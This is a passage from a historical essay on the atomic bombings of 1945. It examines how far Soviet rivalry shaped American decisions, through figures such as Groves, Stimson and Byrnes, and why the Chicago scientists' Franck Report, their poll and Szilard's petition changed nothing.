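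Truman's actions after Nagasaki further support the argument. The order of 25 July had allowed commanders to keep dropping bombs without asking him, until he stepped in. On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb could be ready by the 17th, and Marshall replied that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein believes that Truman had only just understood what he had allowed. Truman also had a diplomatic reason to stop, because Japan's offer to surrender if it could keep the emperor had reached Washington the same day.

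## How far was the bomb meant for the Soviet Union?

The men in charge of the bomb expected the Soviet Union to become an atomic rival, and by the spring of 1945 they wanted to stay ahead of it. That gave them another reason to finish the bomb, but they would have finished it for the war with Japan anyway. Rivalry with the Soviets also made some of them, above all Byrnes, keener to use the bomb, though it probably wasn't the main reason they used it.

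This question involves three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that American officials expected a Soviet rival, that they built the bomb because of that rival, and that they bombed Japan for the same reason. An official could think that Stalin would build a bomb and still want to avoid an arms race. He could also want an American stockpile after the war without wanting to drop a bomb on a Japanese city. Much of the commonly quoted evidence shows only that American officials distrusted Moscow, which is the easiest part to prove.

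### What Groves said in 1954

Groves made the best-known statement on the subject in April 1954, at the hearing that led to Oppenheimer losing his security clearance. He testified that from about two weeks after he took charge of the project, there was never "any illusion on my part but that Russia was our enemy", and that he had run it on that basis. He had taken charge in September 1942, when the Soviet Union was doing most of the fighting against Germany.

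Groves may well have been talking here about how he guarded the project, rather than admitting that he built the bomb to threaten Moscow. The hearing was about whether Oppenheimer, who had had many communist friends, could be trusted with secrets. When the chairman asked whether the work had become more urgent towards the end of the war, Groves answered that it had been urgent from the start, because Stimson had told him to bring the war to an end.

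Groves also had reasons to sound tough in 1954. The public knew by then that spies had passed his project's secrets to the Soviet Union, and he had personally ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943 despite the doubts of his own security officers. He told the hearing that he would not clear Oppenheimer now under his reading of the current law. A general in that position would want people to know that he had never trusted the Soviets. About ten years later he put it more mildly to Freed, saying he had meant a future enemy. He said he had tried to keep the secret from every other country because it belonged to the Americans who had paid for it.

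Groves's wartime papers are less dramatic, but they are better evidence because he wrote them before the Cold War. In his memorandum of 23 April 1945, he put Russia under the heading "Allies" and listed only Germany and Japan under "Enemy". The headings may have been a formality. He did warn that the Russians had been trying since early 1943 to find out about the project through diplomats and spies, and that army intelligence and the FBI were watching them.

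So Groves distrusted the Soviets during the war, which fits the remark Rotblat remembered from dinner. But nothing Groves wrote at the time suggests he would have worked more slowly if he had trusted them.

### Bohr's plan to tell Moscow

Bohr expected a Soviet bomb too, and he concluded that the Allies should tell Stalin about theirs. According to Atomic Archive, he knew the Russians had been aware of the Manhattan Project since 1942 and was convinced they would do everything they could to catch up. Secrecy would therefore gain the Allies only a little time.

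He thought the timing of the news would matter a great deal. If Stalin heard nothing about the bomb from his allies until they destroyed a city with it, Stalin would take their silence as a threat and build his own as fast as possible. If they told him earlier that the bomb was coming, without explaining how to make it, the three governments might agree on controls while they were still fighting on the same side.

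The obvious weakness of Bohr's plan was that Stalin might listen and then keep working on a bomb in secret. Bohr could not make him accept inspectors. But Bohr was not asking the Allies to hand over anything that would speed up a Soviet bomb, so they would have risked fairly little by trying.

Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August, but in September he joined Churchill in rejecting the idea at Hyde Park. Churchill wrote to Cherwell soon afterwards that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". But Bush recorded in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of 23 September that he and Groves both saw little danger of Bohr giving away the more secret parts of the work.

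Bush shared many of Bohr's worries but had only a garbled idea of his plan. At the White House on 22 September, Roosevelt wanted to know whether Bohr could be trusted, and how the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, who had arranged for Bohr to see the president, had heard of the project. In his notes, Bush summarized Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control of the bomb after the war, the last of which was almost the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

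Roosevelt favoured a close partnership with Britain. He told Bush that the two countries should share everything about the bomb after the war, and he talked about the need to keep the British Empire strong. Bush feared this would spoil relations with Russia, but he did not want to disagree with the president in front of Cherwell, so he said only that he hoped the Russians would join in open scientific discussion after the war.

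Bush did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had already settled the matter. Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park agreement to any of his advisers, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. Stimson eventually had to ask the British for a copy, as Churchill mentions in his covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### How long would the monopoly last?

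Bush took his worries to Stimson three days after the White House meeting. His *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of 25 September gives his fullest account of them. He believed that Roosevelt hoped to keep the bomb closely held between himself and Churchill and use it to control the peace of the world. Bush thought this might drive the Russians to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash in perhaps 20 years. He saw much less danger of a secret race if all countries shared their science.

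Stimson agreed that they should explore international control, but he was exhausted and doubted that anyone could get Roosevelt to concentrate on it for long enough. Bush offered to write a short paper with Conant, and Stimson gladly accepted.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant sent their memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on 30 September 1944. They warned that any country with good scientists and industry could reach America's present position in three or four years, and that a lucky discovery might put another country ahead. They therefore wanted the government to publish most of the story once it had demonstrated a bomb, withholding only the military and manufacturing details. An international body would then oversee a free exchange of science, with the right to inspect laboratories and factories. They suggested that the demonstration could take place in America, with a warning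 to Japan afterwards.

Bush and Conant's estimate was much more accurate than Groves's. Groves thought the Soviets might need 20 years, partly because he believed they had very little good uranium ore. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies.

The two memoranda show that the project's scientific leaders took a Soviet bomb seriously while Germany was still fighting. They do not show that those leaders wanted to hurry the American bomb because of it. Bush and Conant concluded instead that a short lead was worth little and that the United States should trade it for an agreement. They were still arguing for this in July 1945, when they asked the Interim Committee to support a scientific exchange with Russia through the United Nations. *Notes for Chapter Eight*, part of the source notes to the historian Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood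 of the Bomb*, treats the exchange as a first step towards wider cooperation on control.

### The attempt to control the world's uranium

Groves, meanwhile, was working to make the monopoly last. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust, a joint body chaired by Groves, to buy uranium outside their own countries. The two governments contributed equally to its $25 million fund. In September, Britain and the United States made an agreement with Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had by far the richest known deposits. The agreement let the two countries buy and ship out a large amount of ore immediately and gave them some control over the rest for another ten years.

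Groves told Stimson that buying Congolese ore was part of a policy of "gaining control of uranium ores throughout the world". He also gave a practical reason, that America should not finish the war with its own ore and Canada's almost used up. That would have been a sensible reason to buy the ore whether or not the Soviet Union existed.

But it doesn't explain everything Groves was buying. He also wanted control of thorium, a metal that could be turned into explosive material in a reactor, though neither of the wartime bombs used it. The Americans had spoken to the president of Brazil about thorium, planned an agreement with the Netherlands, and expected Britain to make another with the Indian state of Travancore. Together with the ten-year term in the Congo, these efforts show that Groves was preparing for a long competition. The most likely opponent was the Soviet Union, though the agreements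 did not name one.

Groves kept seeking ore after the first bomb worked. Within hours of the Trinity test, according to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, he was on the telephone to his secretary about talks to obtain more.

### Oranienburg and the race across Germany

In the spring of 1945 Groves also tried to keep German uranium and scientists away from the Soviets. The Auer company's plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, turned uranium ore into metal. It lay in the planned Soviet occupation zone, so the Alsos mission had no chance of reaching it first. Groves asked Marshall to have it bombed. On 15 March, more than 600 American bombers dropped about 1,500 tons of high explosive on the town. They attacked the German army's headquarters at Zossen on the same day, partly to disguise the purpose of the Oranienburg raid.

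Groves wrote openly in his memoirs that he had wanted to keep the plant, which turned ore into metal, from the Russians. In his April 1945 memorandum for Stimson, he mentioned its destruction in the paragraph on Germany and did not give the Russians as a reason.

Groves may still have had some fear of a German bomb. The day after the raid he wrote cautiously to Bissell about the Strasbourg papers, and the Americans had not yet found the missing ore. But Germany was collapsing, and a uranium metal factory could not have given it a bomb in the weeks it had left. A wish to keep the factory from the Soviets better explains such a large raid, even though Groves first published that explanation during the Cold War.

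The ore that Lansdale and Pash found near Stassfurt was also in the future Soviet zone. An American staff officer worried about how the Russians would react if the team removed it. When the question reached General Omar Bradley, the army group commander, he reportedly answered, "To hell with the Russians," and the Americans took the ore away.

Heisenberg's laboratory was in territory that the French were due to occupy. Groves did not trust the French to keep its secrets, because Joliot-Curie was a communist and might pass them to Moscow. He considered sending an American force across the path of the French army to get there first, but Pash's smaller group did so instead. Groves wrote later that Heisenberg was "worth more to us than ten divisions of Germans" and would have been invaluable to the Russians.

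The effort had limited success. Soviet physicists who searched Germany that summer found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds that the Americans had missed. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, reportedly thought this had saved them about a year. The Soviets also recruited Nikolaus Riehl, the Auer chemist who knew how to make pure uranium metal.

These operations are stronger evidence than what Groves said in 1954, because he carried them out during the war. They leave little doubt that he expected a Soviet rival. But he could have kept uranium from Stalin without dropping a bomb on Japan, and he would have wanted to do so even if the American bomb had failed.

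### Was the rivalry a reason to finish the bomb?

The best evidence that the bomb was meant for the Soviet Union comes from the Interim Committee's meeting of 31 May 1945. That morning, Marshall suggested inviting two well-known Russian scientists to watch the Trinity test. Byrnes objected that Stalin would then ask to become a partner. Byrnes thought the United States should "push ahead as fast as possible in production and research" to stay ahead, while trying to improve its relations with Russia, and most of the others agreed.

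This gave the members a reason, independent of Germany or Japan, to keep making bombs. Groves had written much the same to Stimson a month earlier, saying that America had to keep its lead. This reason also helps explain the extra plants at Oak Ridge, which Groves did not expect to be ready until February 1946.

Still, the rivalry explains the long programme better than it explains the rush to finish the first bombs. If the Soviets were at least three or four years behind, America could have slowed down in the summer of 1945 and kept most of its lead. Its only Soviet deadline was the coming conference with Stalin at Potsdam. The war with Japan was a reason to hurry because men were dying in it every day.

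Even without a Soviet rival, Stimson and Groves would almost certainly have finished the bomb for use on Japan, as they had been planning to do since at least 1944. If Japan had surrendered in the spring of 1945, they would probably still have finished it, because the plants were running and they wanted to stay ahead, but they would have had much less need to work through the night.

Something close to this second case happened in August, after Japan had surrendered. Oppenheimer sent word through Harrison that the scientists did not want to work on a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, unless the government ordered them to on grounds of national policy. According to Harrison's note of 18 August, cited in Brotherhood of the Bomb, Byrnes still wanted Oppenheimer and his colleagues to keep going at full force. Five days later Groves told Marshall that he planned to make "the maximum number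 of bombs" he could without wasting money or uranium. With the war over, staying ahead had become one of the main reasons to continue.

### Stimson's "master card"

Stimson had been thinking about how to use the bomb in dealing with the Soviets since at least the end of 1944. On 31 December he told Roosevelt that he knew the Soviets were spying on the project. He did not believe America could keep the secret permanently, but he thought it should get something in return before sharing it. Roosevelt said he thought he agreed.

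After Truman became president, Stimson asked to see him about a secret matter that had "such a bearing on our present foreign relations" that it could not wait much longer. Truman had just had an angry meeting about Poland with the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 25 April Stimson brought Groves's long memorandum and a short paper of his own. In his paper, Stimson predicted that within four months America would probably have a bomb that could destroy a whole city. He warned that America could not keep its monopoly for ever, and that Russia was probably the only other country that could start making bombs in the next few years.

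Groves later noted that they had put a lot of emphasis on foreign relations, particularly with Russia. Groves's paper was mainly about building the bomb and using it on Japan, while Stimson's was almost entirely about what it would do to the world afterwards. Stimson did not ask Truman whether to use the bomb or recommend using it to impress Stalin.

Stimson's diary from May 1945 suggests more strongly that he had the Soviet Union in mind. On the 14th he compared America's economic strength and its new weapon to a royal straight flush, the best hand in poker, and wrote that the government must not be foolish in how it played the hand. The next day he wrote that it would be terrible to gamble for such high stakes in diplomacy without "your master card in your hand". On 6 June he and Truman discussed what they might ask the Soviets for in return for a share in atomic control, including settlements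 in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

Stimson clearly wanted to bargain with the bomb, but for that he needed a bomb that worked, and the test in New Mexico could show that he had one. A secret test would have impressed nobody in Moscow by itself, so he might have thought that using the bomb on Japan would strengthen his bargaining position. He did not write that this was a reason for using it. When he defended the attacks in his diary and letters, he wrote about ending the war.

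By 11 September 1945, Stimson had changed his mind about bargaining with the bomb. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) wrote that he no longer thought America could use it to pressure the Soviet Union into becoming a freer country. He now wanted to approach the Soviets directly about controlling the bomb. He warned that they would only trust the Americans less if the Americans kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

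### What did Byrnes tell Szilard?

Byrnes is the official most often accused of wanting to bomb Japan to impress the Soviets. Much of the case against him rests on Szilard's visit to his home in Spartanburg, South Carolina, on 28 May 1945. Szilard had tried to see Truman, but the president's staff sent him to Byrnes instead. He took along Urey and Walter Bartky, a dean at the University of Chicago. He wanted to warn Byrnes that testing and using the bomb could start an arms race with Russia.

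In Szilard's account, Byrnes was worried about the Soviet troops in eastern Europe and thought that showing the bomb's power would make Russia "more manageable" there. He did not argue that America had to use the bomb to defeat Japan. He said that Szilard, as a Hungarian, surely would not want the Russians to stay in Hungary. He also asked how anyone could get money from Congress for atomic research without showing results for the $2 billion already spent, and said Groves had told him Russia had no uranium. Szilard was amazed that anyone thought brandishing the bomb would make the Russians easier to deal with.

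Byrnes told the story differently in his 1958 memoirs, leaving out the remark about Russia. He remembered Szilard complaining that the scientists did not know enough about government policy and asking that they discuss it with the cabinet. Byrnes thought this was a bad idea. He disliked Szilard's manner and his wish to make policy, and found the other two men less aggressive.

Neither man was a neutral witness. Szilard spent the years after the war campaigning against the arms race, and his story made Byrnes look reckless. Byrnes had good reason to leave the remark out, since by 1958 people were already asking whether America had bombed Japan for diplomatic reasons.

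Other evidence makes Szilard's version believable. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James F. Byrnes* quotes Byrnes as saying that the bomb might let America "dictate our own terms" when the war ended, a line from Truman's memoirs recalling a conversation in April 1945. Byrnes could have meant terms for Japan as well as for the Soviet Union. Stimson's diary entry for 4 September 1945, quoted in *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, is clearer. Stimson wrote that Byrnes, who was about to meet Molotov in London, looked forward to having the bomb "in his pocket" as a great weapon for getting through the talks.

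It didn't work. Molotov made jokes about the bomb, and the conference broke up without an agreement.

So Byrnes probably did tell Szilard something like this, and he was close to Truman and sat on the Interim Committee when it recommended using the bomb. But in Szilard's account, Byrnes also cited the need to justify the money to Congress. Byrnes wanted to end the war, too. We can't tell from Szilard's account which of these reasons mattered most to Byrnes, or whether he would have opposed using the bomb if the Soviets had not been a concern.

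### The argument over atomic diplomacy

The British physicist Patrick Blackett argued in 1948 that the bombings were more the first big operation of a diplomatic war with Russia than the last act of the Second World War. The American historian Gar Alperovitz developed the idea in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) and in a much longer book in 1995. Atomic diplomacy means using the bomb, or the memory of its use, to gain bargaining power over another state.

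Alperovitz argues that Truman had alternatives to the bomb. The invasion of Kyushu was not due until 1 November, so he had nearly three months after Hiroshima to try them. He could have promised that Japan could keep its emperor, or waited for the Soviet Union to attack Japan in August, as Stalin had agreed to do. Some of Truman's advisers thought that these steps might end the war, and on 17 July Truman wrote in his diary that Japan would be finished when the Soviets came in. Alperovitz argues that if Truman knew this and still would not wait, he must have had another reason to use the bomb, most likely to make Stalin easier to deal with in Europe and to limit his gains in Asia.

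The evidence about Byrnes supports this argument. Navy Secretary James Forrestal wrote in his diary on 28 July that Byrnes was very anxious to finish the war with Japan before the Russians got in. Byrnes was thinking especially of Dairen and Port Arthur, two harbours in Manchuria.

Bernstein agrees with Alperovitz that American leaders hoped the bomb would help them with the Soviets, but he regards this as a bonus. He thinks their long-held assumption that they would use the bomb was reason enough, and that they would have used it in much the same way if they had expected no trouble with Stalin. The bonus made them less inclined to look for a way to avoid using it. Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) puts more weight on Roosevelt, who had already chosen to keep the bomb secret from Stalin and had seen its possible value in diplomacy. Truman took over that policy along with the plan to use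 the bomb on Japan.

Alperovitz responds that an old assumption may explain why Groves and the Target Committee carried on, but not why Truman held to it in July, when his advisers had given him other options. Bernstein replies that Truman and his advisers did not see these options as replacements for the bomb. None was sure to work alone, and they meant to use every kind of pressure they had until Japan surrendered.

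Other historians reject more of Alperovitz's case. Robert Maddox accused him in 1973 of quoting documents out of context to make them fit. Richard Frank used Japanese messages that the Americans had decoded in 1945 to argue that Japan was not close to surrendering. In July the Japanese ambassador in Moscow urged his government to accept unconditional surrender if it could keep the emperor, and the foreign minister refused. A promise about the emperor might therefore not have been enough. Critics also point out that Truman went to Potsdam hoping to confirm that Stalin would join the war against Japan, which is hard to explain if his main aim was to keep Stalin out of it.

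Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005) falls somewhere between the two sides. Hasegawa argues that Truman wanted to force Japan to surrender before the Soviets could enter the war, but also had other reasons to use the bomb, such as avoiding an invasion. He thinks the Soviet attack on 9 August did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender.

Bernstein's position fits the earlier history of the project best. The plan to use the bomb on Japan took shape during 1944, before Truman and Byrnes had any say. At that time Roosevelt still hoped to work with Stalin after the war and wanted Soviet help in the Pacific. If the bombings had been mainly a message to Moscow, somebody would have had to change the plan's purpose, and nobody seems to have done so.

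Alperovitz has a better case when he explains why American leaders had little interest in waiting for the Soviets to enter the war. On 17 July Truman wrote that the Soviets would finish Japan. In his diary the next day, he predicted that the Japanese would give up before Russia came in, once the bomb appeared over their country. He liked that prospect, and Byrnes liked it even more. But waiting would have meant holding back a weapon that Truman's commanders were ready to use, while the war was still killing Americans. He would have had little reason to do that even if he had trusted Stalin completely.

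## Why did the scientists' objections in 1945 change nothing?

The scientists who objected to the plans for the bomb failed mainly because the officials who heard them had already decided to use it to end the war, and the government's own scientific advisers agreed. Groves made things worse by holding back a poll and a petition until the attack was days away. But almost none of the objectors wanted to stop the project. They disagreed with the government about how the bomb should first be revealed to the world, so the work would have continued even if they had won.

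### Why the protest came from Chicago

By early 1945 the Met Lab's scientists had finished most of their work, so they had time to talk. Many of them had joined because of Germany. In *Case study*, Smith (1976) describes how, as Germany's defeat came closer, people at the laboratory turned from military necessity to the ethics of using the bomb and its control after the war. Byers thinks that many of the project's scientists stopped worrying about a German bomb and began worrying about a post-war arms race, a worry that did not end when Germany surrendered.

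The scientists at Los Alamos also trusted their director, Oppenheimer, to speak for them. Ross (2025), in *We're Still Living With the Decisions Made During the Trinity Tests*, quotes Peierls, who was by then working there. Peierls knew that Oppenheimer sat on a committee and talked to the people at the top, and relied on him to put reasonable ideas across.

Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab's work in Chicago, sat on the same panel. On 2 June he told his scientists what the Interim Committee had concluded. They were not reassured, and according to the Department of Energy they decided to produce a "second opinion".

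### Szilard's approach to Roosevelt

Szilard had started earlier, in March 1945, when he went back to Einstein, who had helped him reach Roosevelt in 1939. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45*, Einstein (1945) asked the president to give Szilard's views his personal attention, but admitted that he did not know what those views were, because the secrecy rules did not allow Szilard to tell him. He could say only that Szilard was worried about the lack of contact between the scientists and the cabinet members who made policy.

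Einstein's letter to Roosevelt of March 25, 1945 was much weaker than his 1939 letter, which had warned of a definite danger. Roosevelt died 18 days later, before Szilard could see him. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was not persuaded.

Szilard had worried about an arms race for years. Cherwell, who employed him at Oxford before the war, remembered him proposing then that scientists agree not to help turn chain reactions into weapons. When the two met in Washington in May 1943, Szilard kept returning to the subject. He had worked on the bomb despite this worry because he feared Germany, and by the spring of 1945 that fear was nearly gone.

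### The argument of the Franck Report

James Franck, a refugee from Germany with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired the committee that wrote the second opinion. Its other members were Szilard, Seaborg, Eugene Rabinowitch, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson and J. C. Stearns. Stearns was apparently the same man who had presented the list of Japanese cities to the Target Committee a month before. Rabinowitch drafted the opinion, and the committee finished it on 11 June.

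*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that America could not protect itself by staying ahead in atomic weapons. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, and the Russians had understood them since 1940. Russia covered a fifth of the world's land and would surely find uranium. American industry could produce more and better bombs than anyone else's, but a larger stockpile would not stop an enemy who struck first, perhaps with bombs already hidden in American cities.

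The United States would also be unusually easy to hurt, because so much of its industry and population was concentrated in a few large cities. The committee calculated that a country with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more. Without an international agreement, the only defence they could think of was to scatter the cities and factories across the country. They knew this sounded unrealistic, and mentioned it to show how badly America needed an agreement.

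The Franck Report argued that every country had reason to want an agreement to prevent nuclear war, and that the obstacle was mistrust. The first use of the bomb could make that mistrust worse. If America built the bomb secretly and then dropped it without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe that America wanted to abolish it. The report compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Polls showed that the public opposed using gas on Japan even to shorten the war.

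The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it in war and was ready to give it up if others did. The report left open the possibility of bombing Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after telling Japan to surrender or at least to evacuate the target area.

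If no agreement was possible, Franck and his colleagues argued for still more secrecy. They thought other countries would need three or four years to make up America's head start and eight to ten to draw level, and that any explosion, even a demonstration, would prompt them to start. America should therefore put off revealing the bomb for as long as it could and use the time to extend its lead. The committee recognized that Congress might not pay for years of work on a weapon nobody had seen, and that other countries might grow suspicious if they learned of the work.

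The Franck committee answered the objection that scientists who had started the work could hardly complain when the government wanted to use the result. Its members replied that they had worked so fast because they feared Germany would build the bomb and use it without scruple. An army censor later blotted out the next sentence. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered it from an original copy. It warned that other countries might see America as "a nascent Germany" if it used the bomb early and without notice, though Wellerstein was unsure of the word "nascent".

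The other objection was that Congress and the public would want a return on their money, as Byrnes had told Szilard two weeks earlier. The committee answered that people could accept keeping a weapon only for extreme emergencies, as they had with poison gas, and that the plants would be useful in peacetime.

The Franck Report correctly predicted a nuclear arms race, and the first Soviet test came four years later. Its proposal to demonstrate the bomb first is harder to judge, because it depended on Stalin accepting inspectors in return for American restraint, and the report gave little reason to think he would. It also barely addressed whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The committee doubted that the first bombs dropped on Japan would force a surrender, since Tokyo and several other large cities were already mostly ash.

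In Burr's summary, Sherwin points out that the committee and Truman's circle both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Russians. The committee thought the shock would ruin the chance of an agreement, while men like Byrnes hoped it would make the Russians easier to deal with.

### The Scientific Panel's reply

Compton forwarded the report to Stimson on 12 June. According to Burr, Compton raised doubts about its recommendations but urged Stimson to study it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) leaves open whether Stimson ever saw it. However, Harrison summarised the main arguments for Stimson on 26 June.

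The four members of the Scientific Panel gave their own answer on 16 June in a memorandum of less than two pages, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons. Others wanted to use the bomb at once to save American lives. This second group cared more about preventing war than about banning one weapon, and thought immediate use would also improve the prospects for peace. The panel leaned towards the second group. "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," they wrote, and they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

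The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel gave no calculations and did not describe any demonstration it had considered and rejected. Its members also said they had no special competence in political or military questions, though their main conclusion was about what would make Japan surrender. Oppenheimer later admitted that they knew nothing about the military situation there, which makes that conclusion look even weaker.

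The panel and the Franck committee also judged a demonstration by different standards. Franck's group wanted one chiefly to win the trust of other governments, while the panel rejected it chiefly because they did not expect it to end the war. The panel did endorse the view that military use would help international relations, but they did not explain why it would not cause the loss of trust that Franck feared.

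They did recommend one thing the Chicago scientists would have liked, that before using the bomb the government tell Russia, France and China about its progress on atomic weapons and invite suggestions for cooperation. On 6 June Stimson had told Truman that the Interim Committee wanted to keep the bomb secret until it had been used on Japan, but on 21 June the committee advised Truman to mention the weapon to Stalin at Potsdam. This may be the only point on which the scientists' advice changed anything. The committee still recommended attacking without warning.

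### The poll at the Met Lab

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who was running the laboratory, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945) explains in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to people in their groups. Each person put the number of the choice closest to their own view in an envelope.

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
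|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
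| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels estimated that the 150 voters were about two-thirds of the academic staff he had tried to reach. His memorandum dates the vote to Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts Compton's request before the Trinity test of 16 July, so the vote was probably on Thursday, 12 July.

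Both sides could find support in these figures. The first three rows add up to 87 per cent for some kind of military use, if necessary. Rows two to four add up to 83 per cent for some kind of demonstration first, which is how the journalist Greg Mitchell reads the poll in *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* suggests that somebody manipulated the figures to reach 87 per cent, but simple addition gives that total.

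The second option, which nearly half the voters chose, was ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean exploding a bomb over an empty bay or dropping one on a naval base. A determined defender of the bombings could even apply the phrase to Hiroshima, since Japan had three days to surrender before the attack on Nagasaki. Nobody asked the voters what they meant, but they probably had something milder in mind, because the first option already covered an all-out attack.

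Still, only 15 per cent chose the option closest to what the government was planning, and only 13 per cent wanted to keep the bomb out of the war altogether. Daniels did not offer stopping work as an option.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard had meanwhile decided to appeal directly to the president. In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. Gest, a scientist who signed at Oak Ridge, indicates in his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard did not expect to prevent the bombing but wanted scientists to put their moral objections on record. In his cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), Szilard reminded colleagues that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the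 Nazis, and argued that scientists on the project would have less excuse for silence.

Szilard softened the petition before the final version of 17 July. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) wrote that the signers had until recently feared an atomic attack on America, and that the only defence might have been to strike back with the same weapon. Germany's defeat had removed that danger. He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had still refused, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. He accepted that America might "in certain circumstances" have to use it.

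Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab signed this version of the petition. Atomic Archive gives a total of 88, perhaps because it includes people at other sites. The signers included Wigner, Bartky, and many biologists and junior staff. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilard and Nickson signed. Franck and Rabinowitch did not sign because they thought the petition would undercut their report.

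Szilard also sent the petition to Los Alamos, without success. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he had decided to do nothing. He had no hope of clearing his conscience, and he admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He thought no agreement could outlaw a decisive weapon. The only hope, in his view, was to convince people that another war would be fatal, and for that purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He also denied that building the bomb gave scientists the right to decide how to use it.

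Years later, Teller claimed that he had agreed with Szilard completely but that Oppenheimer had talked him out of collecting signatures. Ross suspects the claim was self-serving, because Teller and Oppenheimer had since fallen out bitterly. Teller's letter gives good reason to doubt it, since he argued there at some length against Szilard's position. But the two accounts agree about the result, and Atomic Archive also says Oppenheimer stopped the petition at Los Alamos.

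Groves was looking for a way to stop Szilard. He asked Cherwell what Szilard had talked about when the two men met in 1943 (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and that Szilard had refused to discuss a technical point because he now worked for the American government.

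Groves held the petition and the poll until 1 August, when officials filed them away. Truman was in Germany and never saw either. After the war, someone drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition and studied these lists, thinks officials used them to punish people.

### What the objectors wanted

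The Franck committee would have allowed an atomic attack on Japan with international approval, and Szilard's final petition would have allowed one if Japan refused to surrender. But Compton helped spread the idea that the Chicago scientists had opposed any such attack, according to American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001).

The Chicago scientists were even less opposed to building the bomb than to using it. The demonstration proposed in the Franck Report required a finished bomb, and the report's alternative plan involved years of further secret development. These scientists had joined the project to deter Germany, but by June 1945 they wanted to use the bomb to persuade other countries to control it. Rotblat had left when the German threat disappeared, while they stayed and tried to influence what came next.

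Oswald Brewster, an engineer who worked on uranium separation for the Kellex Corporation in New York, came closest to rejecting the weapon itself. Mitchell (2020) recounts in *The untold story of the only A-bomb whistleblower OC Brewster* that he had supported the race with Germany. On 24 May 1945 Brewster sent a letter of about 3,000 words through army channels to Truman, Stimson and Byrnes. "This thing must not be permitted on earth," he wrote. He warned that Truman's advisers had careers and $2 billion of spending to justify, and begged the president to consult people with no stake in the project.

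### Why they failed

The objections failed partly because they came late. The Franck committee began work only after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation, and Szilard finished his petition the day after the Trinity test. But earlier advice had little more effect. Bush and Conant had suggested a demonstration to Stimson in September 1944, when there was plenty of time, and Brewster wrote a week before the Interim Committee discussed targets. The committee returned to the question on 21 June, more than six weeks before Hiroshima, and could still have changed its recommendation.

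Groves's control of the channels explains what happened to the petition and the poll better than what happened to the Franck Report, whose arguments reached both the panel and Stimson's office. Brewster's letter got further. Stimson called it a "remarkable document", asked Marshall to read it and took it to Truman, though Mitchell found no sign that Truman read it.

Szilard's petition might have made little difference even if Groves had sent it on at once. The Allies published their surrender terms on 26 July and Japan did not accept them, so Truman could have concluded that he had met Szilard's main condition. Szilard could fairly have disagreed, because the terms were vague about the emperor and did not mention the atomic bomb.

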